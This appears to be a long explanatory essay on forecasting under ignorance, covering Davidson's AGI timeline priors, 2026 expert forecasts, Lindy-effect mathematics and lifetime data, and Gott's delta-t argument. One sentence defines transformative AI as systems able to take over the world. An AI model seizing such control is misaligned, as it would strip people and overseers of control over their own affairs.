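A later start time leaves fewer failures to count. Davidson mostly uses 1956 but also considers 2000, when computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable. With a first-trial probability of 1/100 and yearly trials, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 8.9% if the record starts in 1956 and 12% if it starts in 2000.

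Starting the count long before 1956 changes the forecast only moderately if the early years are given sensible weights. One could start in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have tried to automate their work since the first civilisations. That would cut the chance of AGI by 2036 to 0.22%, but only if a year of ancient history counted as much as a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted each year by world population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven thousand years before 1956 counted as between 139 and 220 modern years, and the chance rose to between 4% and 5%.

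#### First-trial probability

Davidson estimates the first-trial probability from several reference classes, all of which he regards as weak. He gives most weight to technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He lists eleven successes of this kind, which took a median of 75 years. To account for the failures this list omits, he conservatively estimates a 25% chance of success within a century, which implies a first-trial probability of about 1/300.

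The other classes give broadly similar figures. If only two technological changes have transformed work and society as much as AGI might, the chance of AGI arriving in a given year should be below about 1/130. Well-known mathematical conjectures had about a 1/170 chance of being solved in a given year, though he doubts that building AGI is much like proving a theorem. He also checks whether his method would predict too many breakthroughs elsewhere. By his count, scientists in 2020 were working on about ten technologies that could transform society, and he expected fewer than one to arrive in two decades, which suggests a limit of roughly 1/100 a year.

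He settles on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate. The philosopher's stone would get a much lower estimate, because no serious field is trying to make it and there is far more reason to think it impossible.

### From 20% to 8%

Davidson used the record up to 2020 to calculate the chance of AGI by the end of 2036. Laplace's rule, with 64 years of failure and 16 to come, gives 1 − 65/81, or about 20%. Replacing the first-trial probability of 1/2 with 1/300 gives 1 − 363/379, or about 4%.

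That 4% comes from counting every year as an equal trial, but in 2021 the field was growing quickly. Davidson therefore tried counting each 1% increase in total researcher-years as a trial. He estimated that AI research had been growing at about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole. At those rates, a year of AI research contains about two and a half times as many trials as a year in a typical field. The 64 years to 2020 then count as roughly 159 ordinary years, and the next 16 as roughly 40. The chance of AGI by 2036 becomes 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%.

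He also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the most compute (computing power) anyone had used to develop a single AI system. Compute had been growing faster still, because its price was falling and companies were spending more on it. This raised the central figure to 15%, although part of the increase came from giving half the weight to later start times.

| What counts as a trial | First-trial probability of 1/1,000 per year | 1/300 | 1/100 | 1/100 and a start in 2000 |
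|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| A 1% rise in total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| A 1% rise in the most compute used | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

In the table, Davidson converts each yearly first-trial probability into an equivalent for the other kinds of trial. The rows for researcher-years and compute also use lower growth forecasts on the left and higher ones on the right.

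For his overall estimate, Davidson initially gave 30% weight to each kind of trial and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then adjusted the weights because nobody had built AGI by 2020, which gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. More sceptical inputs gave 1% by 2036, and more aggressive ones gave 18%. That range reflects the inputs he found reasonable, and he says others using the method would get different answers.

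Plain Laplace gives an estimate only slightly above the top of Davidson's range, but its reasoning is poor. It starts with a wildly optimistic estimate for 1956 and relies on 64 years without AGI to bring that down. Davidson's estimates start lower and then allow for the growth of the field.

### How much sixty-four years of failure prove

In Davidson's framework, decades of failure to build AGI are only weak evidence that it is far off. With yearly trials and one virtual success, 64 failures reduce an initial annual chance of 1/300 to 1/364, and an initial chance of 1/1,000 to 1/1,064. A forecaster who gives AGI a 1% chance by 2036 would have held almost the same view in 1956. Davidson concludes that a probability much below 5% by 2036 has to come mainly from a belief, formed before the research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

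Years without AGI lower a high starting estimate more than a low one. By 2020, someone who had given AGI a 10% chance of arriving in the first year would give it about a 1.4% chance per year, and an 18% chance of arriving by 2036. If she had also started with a 20% chance that AGI was impossible, the years without it would have raised that chance to 67% and cut her forecast for 2036 to 5.9%. If she had started at 1/300 instead of 10%, the 20% would have risen only to 23%. Davidson thinks 67% is an implausibly strong conclusion to draw from six decades of work, and takes it as a reason to distrust first-trial probabilities above 1/20.

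His argument depends on how he chose the inputs. If the low first-trial probability already reflects the long waits in other research fields, we should expect one more long wait to change little. His conclusion may still be right, but the disagreement is then about the reference classes, where he admits the evidence is thin.

### Unequal trials

Davidson's rule also assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, which is plainly untrue of AI research. Researchers build on earlier results, so success in 1957 was close to impossible no matter how hard AGI is to build. The chance should start very low and rise as researchers make the advances that AGI requires.

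Davidson accepts that the assumption is unrealistic. He suggests that a forecaster could instead start counting once success became possible, but concedes that this replaces a gradual rise with a sudden jump.

His stronger reply is to build the stages into the model and see whether the answer changes. In one version, AGI requires several independent achievements, each with its own first-trial probability, set so that the chance of AGI within the first hundred years is still about 25%. The chance in the early years is then much lower, but after a few decades the models agree to within a factor of two. The probability removed from the early decades has to go to later ones, so the figure for 2036 rises from 4.2% with a single achievement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. A model in which researchers must complete the steps in order behaves similarly.

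He also argues that the forecast depends mainly on the chance of success within the first century and on the growth of the field, so any reasonable model with the same inputs should give a similar figure. He tested only a few alternatives and says the argument isn't conclusive.

The models agree largely because the forecaster in each of them knows only that AGI is unfinished, so for all she knows, just one step might remain. Her forecast for the next decade should be well below Davidson's if she could see that most steps remained, and well above it if she could see that researchers had nearly finished. He deliberately left out such evidence to find a starting point for people who would then add it. He also noted that anyone who could already see in 2021 that AGI would not arrive by 2025 should lower the central estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%.

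### AGI forecasts in late 2026

The evidence that Davidson excluded has since changed a great deal. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of them, driven by models that reason at length before answering. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with AI progress over the previous eighteen months. Superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) and the public underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

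Forecasts of AGI still vary widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed a panel in April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median date was 2047. The panel's definition differs slightly from Davidson's because it requires AI to beat a 90th-percentile professional at most non-physical work but allows it to cost up to five times as much.

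In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave much earlier dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all expect that, unless companies deliberately slow down, AI will probably be so good at AI research by the end of 2027 that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Their main reason was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, largely because AI was helping with the work.

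Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of Lifland and colleagues' models gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one they infer from METR's estimate. The previous winter, the group's forecast had moved in the opposite direction. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its predecessor had. Such large changes in both directions within a year may reflect close attention to the evidence, but they make it hard to treat the latest date as settled.

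Ord argues that when experts with different kinds of knowledge disagree this much, a forecaster should spread her probability over a wide range of dates instead of siding with one camp. He calls this holding broad timelines. In July 2026 he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that his median date for transformative AI was 2038, though he could not rule it out within nine months. By transformative AI he means systems that could take over the world and at least double the pace of scientific progress. His 80% range runs from three years to a hundred.

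Ord's distribution has a long tail, like Davidson's, but he bases it on expert disagreement about the technology rather than the number of years since 1956. His median is also far earlier than any Davidson's inputs suggest, since Davidson's central estimate leaves an 80% chance that nobody will have built AGI by 2100.

With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the calendar-year rule gave AGI a 4.2% chance of arriving by 2036 when the record ended in 2020. Extending the record to the end of 2026 lowers that to 2.6%, because six more years have passed without AGI and only ten remain. Progress in those six years was rapid, but the rule would give the same figure if there had been none. Defining trials by compute or researcher-years accounts for growing effort, but not for what that effort has achieved.

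Davidson anticipated this limitation, writing that such a prior is of little use when forecasters can measure how far a project has come and how fast it is moving, as they can with the number of transistors on a chip. AI research had no comparable measure in 2021, but it now has some partial ones. METR, for example, estimates the length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In the spring survey, the median expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour tasks with an 80% success rate by the end of 2026. METR reported a model at 3.1 hours before the survey had closed. AGI would have to do more than software tasks, so this measure can't supply a date by itself, but it is much more informative than the fact that another year has passed without AGI.

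None of this proves that 8% was a bad starting point. A forecaster who held it in 2021 and now thinks AGI by 2036 is 50% likely must believe that the evidence since then is about 12 times as probable if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. That ratio only has to be 4 for someone who started from Laplace's 20%, but it has to be 99 for someone who started from 1%. Recent progress may be strong enough evidence to bring people who started from 8% or 20% to at least even odds, while someone who started from 1% remains doubtful. People who have seen the same evidence can therefore still disagree because they chose different first-trial probabilities.

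Neither the arrival of AGI in 2028 nor its absence in 2036 would show whether the 8% estimate was right, since events with that probability happen about one time in twelve. Checking calibration requires many forecasts. Davidson suggested collecting the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century and checking how well his method would have predicted them.

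## The Lindy effect: definitions, causes and measured lifetimes

Laplace's rule and its successors are methods for a forecaster who knows very little. The Lindy effect began as a claim about the world, that some kinds of things have more life left the longer they have lasted. Researchers can test that claim by measuring lifetimes, and it fails for several kinds of things that seem ideal candidates. Even then, a forecaster's estimate of how much longer something will last can rise with its age.

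### From comedians to books

The name comes from Lindy's, a New York delicatessen where comedians met to discuss each other's careers. Albert Goldman described their theory in a 1964 magazine article. They thought each comedian had a limited stock of material, so a lot of past exposure was a sign that a career would end sooner. Someone who appeared on television every week would soon run out of material, while someone who made only occasional guest appearances might last for decades.

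The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot reused the name in 1982 but reversed the idea. He wrote that a person will, on average, produce as much again as they have produced so far. In *Antifragile* (2012), the essayist and former options trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb extended the rule to everything without a natural limit on its lifespan. He expects a book that has been in print for forty years to stay in print for another forty. If it survives the next ten, he expects fifty more.

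The name "Lindy effect" now covers three claims. The broad Lindy effect is that expected remaining life rises with age. The mean Lindy effect is that mean remaining life equals present age. The median Lindy effect is that median remaining life equals present age, so everything has an even chance of doubling its age. Taleb's example of the book describes the mean effect, but Ord points out that Taleb commits himself only to the broad one in a footnote in *Antifragile*.

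### Why the strict forms need Pareto lifetimes

A steadily falling hazard is enough for the broad effect. The strict forms need the hazard to fall at a particular rate.

Let M(T) be the mean remaining life at age T. Over a short time, some things end and lose all their remaining life, while the survivors' prospects change. The average comes out right only if the hazard is

h(T) = (1 + M′(T)) / M(T),

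where M′(T) is the rate at which M rises with age. Under the mean Lindy effect, M(T) is T and M′(T) is 1, so the hazard must be 2/T. The median effect requires survival to halve whenever age doubles, and a hazard of 1/T does this.

Any hazard of the form α/T gives the survival function

S(t) = (c/t)^α

for ages above some minimum c. This is the Pareto distribution, named after an economist who used it to describe incomes. As Eliazar showed in *Lindy's Law* (2017), the strict forms lead to Pareto lifetimes, with an exponent α of 2 for the mean and 1 for the median. (Small ripples around the Pareto curve that repeat at every doubling of age would also satisfy the median rule, but there is rarely a reason to expect them.)

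The chance that something of age T lasts a further time t is then (T/(T + t))^α. If α is 1, this is the T/(T + t) formula. The table shows the chances for other values of α.

| Exponent α | Chance of doubling its age | Chance of reaching ten times its age | Median remaining life | Mean remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 71% | 32% | 3 × age | Infinite |
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 1 × age | Infinite |
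| 2 | 25% | 1% | 0.41 × age | 1 × age |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.1% | 0.26 × age | 0.5 × age |

No exponent makes both the mean and the median remaining lifetime equal to the age. If the mean effect holds, a forty-year-old book has an even chance of lasting only another 17 years, and a few books that last for centuries raise the average to forty. If the median effect holds, the book has an even chance of lasting another forty years, and the mean is infinite. The mean can be infinite even if every book eventually disappears, because the distribution gives small probabilities to durations far longer than anyone has observed. Ord therefore thinks the median is safer to use and warns against relying on the extreme tail.

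The choice between the mean and median effects can greatly change an estimate. In *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law*, Balbi and Grimaldi (2024) estimated how long a detectable sign of alien technology, such as a radio signal, is likely to last. They assumed that signals last between one year and a billion years and that astronomers are more likely to detect the longer ones. Under the mean effect, the first signal detected has a 95% chance of lasting less than 20 years, but the same formula gives a limit of about 350 million years under the median effect.

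Neither strict form suits something very new, like the month-old bridge described earlier. *The Median Residual Lifetime* considers a more realistic version, in which the median remaining life rises linearly with age but starts above zero. The survival function becomes (1 + t/c)^(−α), where c acts like extra years of age. Davidson's 299 imaginary years of failed AGI research work in the same way.

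### Sturdier things and sturdier survivors

Taleb's favoured explanation for the effect is that some things gain strength from the shocks they survive, a property he calls antifragility. A hospital that learns from each emergency may be better prepared for the next, in which case its hazard falls because the hospital itself has changed.

A population's hazard can also fall when none of its members becomes more durable. If publishers issue 500 each of the durable books and fashions from the earlier example, about 365 durable books and 62 fashions remain after three years. The share that disappears in a year has fallen from 30% to 16%, because most of the fashions have already gone.

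The effect of this sorting is easy to calculate. At any moment, the population's hazard changes at a rate equal to

(average change in the members' own hazards) − (variance of the hazards among survivors).

The variance can't be negative, so a mixture of sturdy and fragile things always pulls the population's hazard downwards. Sorting alone can therefore make the population's hazard fall but not rise, so a rising hazard is much better evidence about the individual members than a falling one.

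### A constant hazard of unknown size

The same arithmetic applies to a single thing if the forecaster does not know its hazard. Suppose she knows that the hazard is a constant k and treats all values from 0 to K as equally likely. Averaging the survival functions gives

S(t) = (1/K) ∫₀ᴷ e^(−kt) dk = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt).

As t grows, e^(−Kt) soon becomes negligible and S(t) approaches 1/(Kt), which is a Pareto tail with an exponent of 1. If K is 1 per year, something one year old has a 68% chance of doubling its age, compared with 57% at two years and 50.3% at five. The median Lindy effect appears even though the true hazard never changes, because survival makes the higher values of k less credible, as with Laplace's urn.

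The exponent depends on how much probability the forecaster gives to hazards close to zero. If her prior density for the hazard k is proportional to k near zero, instead of flat, the exponent is 2 and she gets the mean effect. More generally, *The Median Residual Lifetime* shows that giving k a gamma distribution, a family that includes both kinds of behaviour near zero, makes the median remaining life rise linearly with age.

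Economists have found the same pattern when valuing future benefits. They often discount these benefits by a fixed percentage a year, but Martin Weitzman showed in 1998 that someone unsure of the right percentage should use a lower rate for the more distant future. Ord notes that the same mathematics applies to an uncertain hazard.

#### When the hazard rises

The effect can survive even if the forecaster knows that the thing is wearing out. Suppose the hazard is k × g(t), where she knows the shape g but not the scale k. Let A(t) be the area under g up to time t. The same averaging gives

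S(t) = (1 − e^(−K × A(t))) / (K × A(t)) ≈ 1 / (K × A(t)),

so the chance of surviving from T to T + t is about A(T)/A(T + t). The median remaining life is the time it takes A to double.

If the hazard grows as a power of time, t^β, then A grows as t^(β+1). A therefore doubles each time age increases by a fixed percentage. This takes longer for older things, so the broad Lindy effect holds. The tail is again Pareto, with an exponent of β + 1. If the hazard rises in proportion to age, the exponent is 2 and the mean remaining life approaches the present age. The thing becomes more likely to fail each year, but its survival is evidence that it was well made, and this evidence outweighs the effect of ageing.

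If the hazard grows exponentially, A eventually doubles in a fixed time, whatever the thing's age, and the Lindy effect disappears. Human risk of death doubles about every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). If a forecaster knew that doubling time but knew nothing about the overall level of risk, her median estimate of an old person's remaining life would settle at about six or seven years. Life tables also give her the level, so her actual estimates fall with age.

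#### When the hazard has a minimum

The derivation also assumes that hazards can be arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose a wooden temple stands in a city where fire destroys 1% of buildings each year, however well their owners maintain them. The temple may face other dangers of unknown size, but its total hazard can't be below 0.01 per year.

If the hazard is known to be at least ε, the forecaster's estimate of it at age t is about ε + 1/t once t is large enough. The 1/t term dominates at first, so her estimate falls quickly, then levels off as it approaches ε. The temple's median remaining life is about 8 years at age 10, 37 years at age 100 and 63 years at age 1,000, and it never exceeds 69 years.

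### A random walk towards failure

In 2021 Taleb proposed a random walk with an absorbing barrier as a mechanism for the Lindy effect. For example, suppose a group of firms start with the same cash reserve. Each firm's reserve is as likely to rise as to fall, and the firm closes if it reaches zero. This mechanism requires neither a mixture nor an unknown hazard.

For long-lived firms, the survival function is inversely proportional to the square root of age, a Pareto tail with an exponent of 1/2, so the median remaining life is three times the current age. A firm that has lasted a long time probably has a large reserve now, since most firms whose reserves came close to zero have already closed. Ord emphasises that long survival is evidence of a large reserve but did not cause it, so this mechanism also differs from antifragility.

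The result depends on the walk having no trend. If reserves tend to shrink even slightly, the hazard eventually settles at a constant level and the Lindy effect fades.

### Effects in the data and effects in the forecast

Ord distinguishes between an empirical Lindy effect, which appears in observed lifetimes, and an epistemic one, which appears in a forecaster's rational estimates. Lifetime data can refute a claim that a kind of thing shows the empirical effect. No experiment can refute the epistemic effect in the same way, because it follows from the forecaster's prior, model and evidence, so critics can only ask whether these were reasonable. Gott's delta-t argument produces an epistemic effect.

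The epistemic and empirical effects can differ, as in the earlier case of an isotope with an unknown half-life. The longer one atom goes without decaying, the longer the forecaster expects to wait. But if she measures thousands of atoms of the same isotope, she will find a constant hazard and so no empirical effect. She will also learn the half-life, which removes the epistemic effect. If a forecaster knows the true distribution of lifetimes, either both effects are present or neither is.

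### Companies

*The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 25,000 companies publicly traded in North America between 1950 and 2009. It counted a company as born when it first reported sales in a financial database, and as dead when it stopped reporting them. In every business sector, the hazard stayed roughly constant as companies aged. A company typically had about an even chance of dying within ten years.

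Thousands of the companies were still trading when the record ended. Leaving them out gave a half-life of only seven years, because it removed many of the longest lives. Methods that included them gave half-lives of 10.5 to 12 years. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45% of the deaths, and business failures (bankruptcy and liquidation) for only 8%.

The point at which a record starts matters here too. Earlier studies of American factories and of Argentinian and Irish newspapers found that new organisations had the highest hazard, as the Lindy effect would suggest. A company that has just listed its shares has already survived its riskiest years and has fresh capital, so a record that starts at the listing misses the early fall in hazard. Slightly fewer companies died in their first years on the market than a constant hazard would predict. *On the Mortality of Companies* finds that the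 calendar period matters as well, with survival falling more steeply among start-ups from 1947 to 1954 than among those founded since 1994.

A constant hazard can't describe very old companies either. At a hazard of 0.1 a year, about 4,500 out of 100 million companies would last a century and probably none would last two. Yet Japan and Europe have companies several hundred years old, and the Japanese firm Kongo Gumi, founded in 578, lasted until 2006. The curve that best fitted Daepp and colleagues' data also levelled off with about 7.5% of the companies still trading. Age seems to be a poor predictor of a listed company's survival over its first few decades, but a small group of companies may have a much lower hazard than the rest.

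### States

*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) found that the risk of a premodern state ending rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries, then levelled off. The pattern appeared in two databases, one of 324 states and one of 291, according to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024). "Shelf life" is misleading, because a state that had lasted 400 years was in about as much danger as one that had lasted 200.

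*The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) describes two smaller studies that had reached different conclusions. One study of 42 empires found a constant hazard, while another of 22 Chinese dynasties found a power law, which implies a falling hazard at long durations. Of the two, only the study of Chinese dynasties supports a Lindy effect among states.

The larger study is better evidence. A mixture of strong and weak states could not have produced the rise by itself. The levelling off after 200 years is harder to interpret, because old states may have stopped becoming more vulnerable, or each may have continued to weaken while the most fragile ones disappeared.

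The dates are also a problem. Kemp, who compiled the larger database, says that they reflect historians' judgements and that a state's "end" may be anything from a complete collapse to a new ruling family. Short-lived states may also have left fewer records. If many of them are missing, the data make young states look safer than they were, and some of the apparent rise in risk with age is an artefact.

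### Species

The best-known evidence for a constant hazard comes from fossils. In 1973 the American biologist Leigh Van Valen studied the lifespans of 25,000 groups of organisms (the figure is from Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*). He found that a long-established species or family was about as likely to go extinct as a new one. His explanation, the Red Queen hypothesis, was that a species gains no lasting advantage by adapting, because its competitors, predators and parasites keep adapting too. Things that improve with experience therefore need not show a Lindy effect if the threats to them improve as fast.

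Van Valen restated the result in *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves*, limiting it to groups of ecologically similar organisms and noting that the extinction rate differs from group to group. A biologist who pooled the groups would see the extinction rate fall with age, because species in the groups with high rates would disappear first. Knowing that a fossil species had lasted ten million years would help her predict how much longer it would last, but would add little if she already knew its group.

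Later work found exceptions. Simpson (2006), in *A Hierarchical View of the Shape of Survivorship Curves*, notes that older genera, or larger groupings, sometimes have lower extinction rates than younger ones. This can happen even if every species has the same constant hazard. An old genus has had time to branch into many species, and it ends only when the last of them dies out, so its own risk of extinction falls as it gains species.

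### Books, technologies and recorded facts

Books and technologies are the favourite examples of the Lindy effect, but their lifetimes are hard to measure. A technology rarely has a clear end date, because a few people usually keep using it. Lists of old technologies still in use also leave out those that vanished.

*Not All Memories Age the Same* (Karhade, 2026) measured how long recorded facts stood before someone replaced them with different ones. In 107 Wikipedia articles, older entries were less likely to be replaced in every category of information studied. The same was true of nine out of ten categories in 1,163 patient records, all except chemotherapy drugs. However, a computer program generated the patient records, so they are evidence about the program's assumptions more than about medicine. The Wikipedia result is an empirical Lindy effect, but it could come from sorting. Editors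 soon correct wrong or temporary entries, and those that remain were probably stable from the start.

### AI agents

AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, show how hard it can be to tell sorting from real sturdiness. Here an agent's "age" is how far it has got through a task, measured by the time a skilled person would need to get that far. A "death" is a mistake the agent does not recover from.

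Ord had previously suggested that agents have a constant hazard, so that doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. He changed his mind after an analysis by Gus Hamilton, which he discusses in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026). Hamilton took METR's data on how often AI models complete tasks of various lengths and fitted a Weibull distribution,

S(t) = e^(−(t/λ)^k).

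λ sets the overall timescale and k sets how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant if k is 1, rises if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, usually around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people attempting the tasks. As models improved, λ grew but k hardly changed.

METR usually reports the length of task that a model completes half the time (its 50% length). The table compares how often agents with the same 50% length succeed on much shorter and much longer tasks.

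| Value of k | One-tenth of the 50% length | 50% length | Ten times the 50% length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 93% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 (typical AI model) | 84% | 50% | 6% |
| 0.37 (people) | 74% | 50% | 20% |

One explanation is that agents become more reliable during a task, since the start may be the riskiest part, when an agent has to work out what the task requires. But the tasks also differ in ways other than length. If each kind of task has its own constant hazard, the kinds with high hazards will cause most of the early failures, and the pooled hazard will fall even though the agent's reliability never changes.

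More data of the same kind could not settle the question, because every Weibull curve with k below 1 exactly matches the curve of some mixture of constant hazards. Researchers would need to run repeated experiments on a single object, as Ord recommended in 2023 for telling such cases apart. They could give one model the same long task many times and record where it fails. If its hazard falls within that one task, differences between tasks can't be the reason.

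The gap between AI models and people is ambiguous for the same reason. People may be better at noticing and correcting their mistakes late in a task, but the human figures may also combine data from people of very different abilities, which would lower k even if nobody became more reliable as they worked.

The estimates for individual models are noisy too. Ord had expected Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to have a k close to the human value, because its results were very good at the 50% level but only average at 80%. Its k was instead similar to that of other AI models, which puzzled him. The log-logistic curve fitted the data slightly better than the Weibull. The two curves' estimates of the length of task that a model can complete 99% of the time differ by a factor of twenty, and it isn't possible to tell from the data which is right.

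### Perishable and non-perishable things

Taleb expects the Lindy effect in things that are not perishable. Each extra day may lengthen the remaining life expectancy of a non-perishable thing, such as a book, but shortens that of a perishable one, such as a person. He suggests that non-perishable things have an informational component. The distinction works well in extreme cases, such as milk with a fixed expiry date or a text that people can copy indefinitely.

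Ord gives counterexamples to the idea that informational things show the Lindy effect and perishable things don't. Frogs are perishable, but their prospects improve with age for much of their lives, as do those of many insects and grasses. Buildings can show the effect although they don't seem especially informational, while humans don't show it even though they carry a genetic code that helps repair their bodies. Ord suggests that humans may differ from Lindy things because their hazard rate grows exponentially, not because their age has an absolute limit.

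Companies, states and species are also a problem for Taleb's claim. They have no fixed limit on their lifespans and can adapt to shocks, but the largest studies found a roughly constant hazard for listed companies and for species within similar groups, and a rising one for young states. Taleb can reply that he only said survival "may" lengthen the life expectancy of non-perishable things. That makes his claim easier to defend, but much less useful for deciding whether an old company is a safer bet than a new one.

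Taleb gives a more mathematical version of the distinction in *Some (mis)Understanding of life Expectancy, with some good news* (2021), on his website Fooled by Randomness. He classifies lifetimes by the ratio of expected total life to present age. If the ratio stays above 1 at great ages, the thing is Lindy. If it approaches 1, Taleb says life expectancy falls with age, except in the borderline case where remaining life settles at a fixed length. This omits cases such as a Weibull distribution with k = 0.6, where mean remaining life grows without limit but more slowly than age. The ratio then approaches 1, so Taleb's test puts these lifetimes in the same class as human ones, although they show the broad Lindy effect.

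Taleb also holds that the effect applies at every level of detail, to each type of car as well as to cars in general. Radioactive isotopes are a clear exception. A mixture of isotopes shows the effect because the atoms that have lasted longest are mostly the more stable ones, but no single isotope shows it.

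## Gott's delta-t argument and the dispute over the random observer

Gott's delta-t argument appears to require only that a forecaster know how old something is and assume that she has come across it at no special point in its life. Laplace's rule, by contrast, needs a prior, and the Lindy effect needs either a prior or a set of measured lifetimes.

Gott had the idea in 1969, when he visited the Berlin Wall on a summer holiday. The Wall was then eight years old. In *A grim reckoning*, Gott (1997) recalls that he had no special knowledge of East–West relations and had not come to see the Wall go up or come down. His visit therefore seemed to fall at a random moment in the Wall's existence, with a 50% chance of being in the middle half. At the start of that half, a quarter of the Wall's life would be over, and it would stand for another three times its present age. At the end, three-quarters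 would be over, and it would stand for another third of its present age. He told a friend that the Wall had a 50% chance of standing for between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later.

Gott set out the general argument in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (*Nature*, 1993). Since Copernicus argued that the Earth goes round the Sun, astronomers have found it a good working rule to assume that their location is not special. Gott applied this rule to moments in time as well as places.

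### Deriving the rule

Let T be the thing's present age and L its total lifetime, which the forecaster does not know. The fraction of its life that has passed is r = T/L. If she observes the thing at a random moment in its life, r is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the chance that r is below any value x in that range is x.

The thing lasts at least a further time t if L is at least T + t, or in other words if r is at most T/(T + t). The chance of that is

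P(at least t more) = T/(T + t).

For a 95% interval, she leaves out the first and last fortieths of the thing's life. If r is 1/40, the remaining life is 39 times the age, and if r is 39/40, it is 1/39 of the age. There is therefore a 95% chance that

T/39 < remaining life < 39T.

The upper limit of Gott's 95% interval is 1,521 times the lower one. The 50% interval he used for the Berlin Wall is much narrower, from T/3 to 3T.

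The derivation uses no facts about walls and assumes nothing about how long they usually last. Gott has applied the result to Stonehenge, General Motors, the Conservative Party and himself.

### From the Wall to the human species

*Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, so the rule gives it a 95% chance of lasting another 5,100 to 7.8 million years. Gott points out that this fits what we know of similar species. *Homo erectus* lasted 1.6 million years and the Neanderthals 300,000, while the average for mammal species is two million.

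Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, gives a more exact comparison between humans and other mammals. Assuming a constant risk of extinction, a typical mammal species has a 95% chance of lasting between 50,000 and 7.4 million more years. Only the upper limit is close to the delta-t argument's limit for humans, although Gott finds the similarity between the two ranges sobering. The lower limits differ by a factor of ten, and the median is 200,000 years under the delta-t argument but about 1.4 million for the mammal.

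Gott also applies the argument to human spaceflight, which was 32 years old in 1993 and by his reasoning had a 95% chance of lasting between 10 months and 1,248 years more. People might therefore lose the ability to leave the Earth long before the species is likely to die out, so he wants them to found a self-supporting colony on Mars while they still can.

The Carter–Leslie doomsday argument differs from Gott's because it counts births instead of years. According to Scientific American's *Can math predict the end of humanity?*, it gives a 50% chance, at today's birth rate, that the last human will be born between 295 and 2,659 years from now. Gott's 50% interval for the end of the species is 67,000 to 600,000 years from now.

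### Forty-four shows and 313 leaders

On 27 May 1993, the day his paper came out, Gott looked up all 44 Broadway and off-Broadway shows listed in *The New Yorker* and telephoned each theatre to ask how long its show had been open. *Marisol* had been open for 7 days and ran for another 10. *Kiss of the Spider Woman* had been open for 24 days and ran for another 765, not far short of its upper limit of 936. *Cats* had been open for 3,885 days and ran for another 2,663.

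By 2007, 40 of the shows had closed, all within their 95% limits. By 2016, 42 had closed within the limits and two were still open, according to a count quoted in *Please remember to return your library books before then* (2017), a discussion on the web forum MetaFilter.

Gott did the same for the 313 heads of state and government who were in power that day. In his 2007 paper he reported that, assuming nobody stays in office past the age of 100, the rule had been right about 295 of them and wrong about 17, with one case undecided. It was right in 94.55% of the decided cases.

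These results are very close to what a 95% interval should give, but the test is easy to pass. The physicist Carlton Caves, Gott's most persistent critic, objects in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000) that the intervals are so wide that anyone could have written down something similar and been right. *Nature*, for example, was 123 years old in 1993, so the rule's prediction will be correct if the journal closes at any time between 1996 and about 6800.

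The individual predictions that Gott reports are even weaker evidence. He made his forecast about the Wall in private, and published the method only after the forecast had come true. In 1996 he gave the Chicago White Sox, who had not won baseball's World Series since 1917, a 95% chance of winning it between 1999 and 5077, and he counts their victory in 2005 as a success. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, calculates that under the rule they had only a 10% chance of winning by 2005. If every team had an equal chance each year, they would have had a 26% chance, so the victory is better evidence for that assumption than for Gott's rule.

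### Calibrated but inaccurate

Ord points out that Gott's estimate is calibrated for any set of lifetimes if the observer arrives at random, but that it can still be very inaccurate.

Suppose a city leases its land for either 10 or 100 years, and one lease of each kind begins every year. At any time, 10 short leases and 100 long ones are running. A visitor picks one of the 110 at random. The delta-t argument gives an even chance that the lease has at least as long left as it has already run.

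| Age of the lease | Short leases running | Long leases running | Share with at least as long left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 5 to 10 years | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 10 to 50 years | 0 | 40 | 100% |
| 50 to 100 years | 0 | 50 | 0% |
| All ages | 10 | 100 | 50% |

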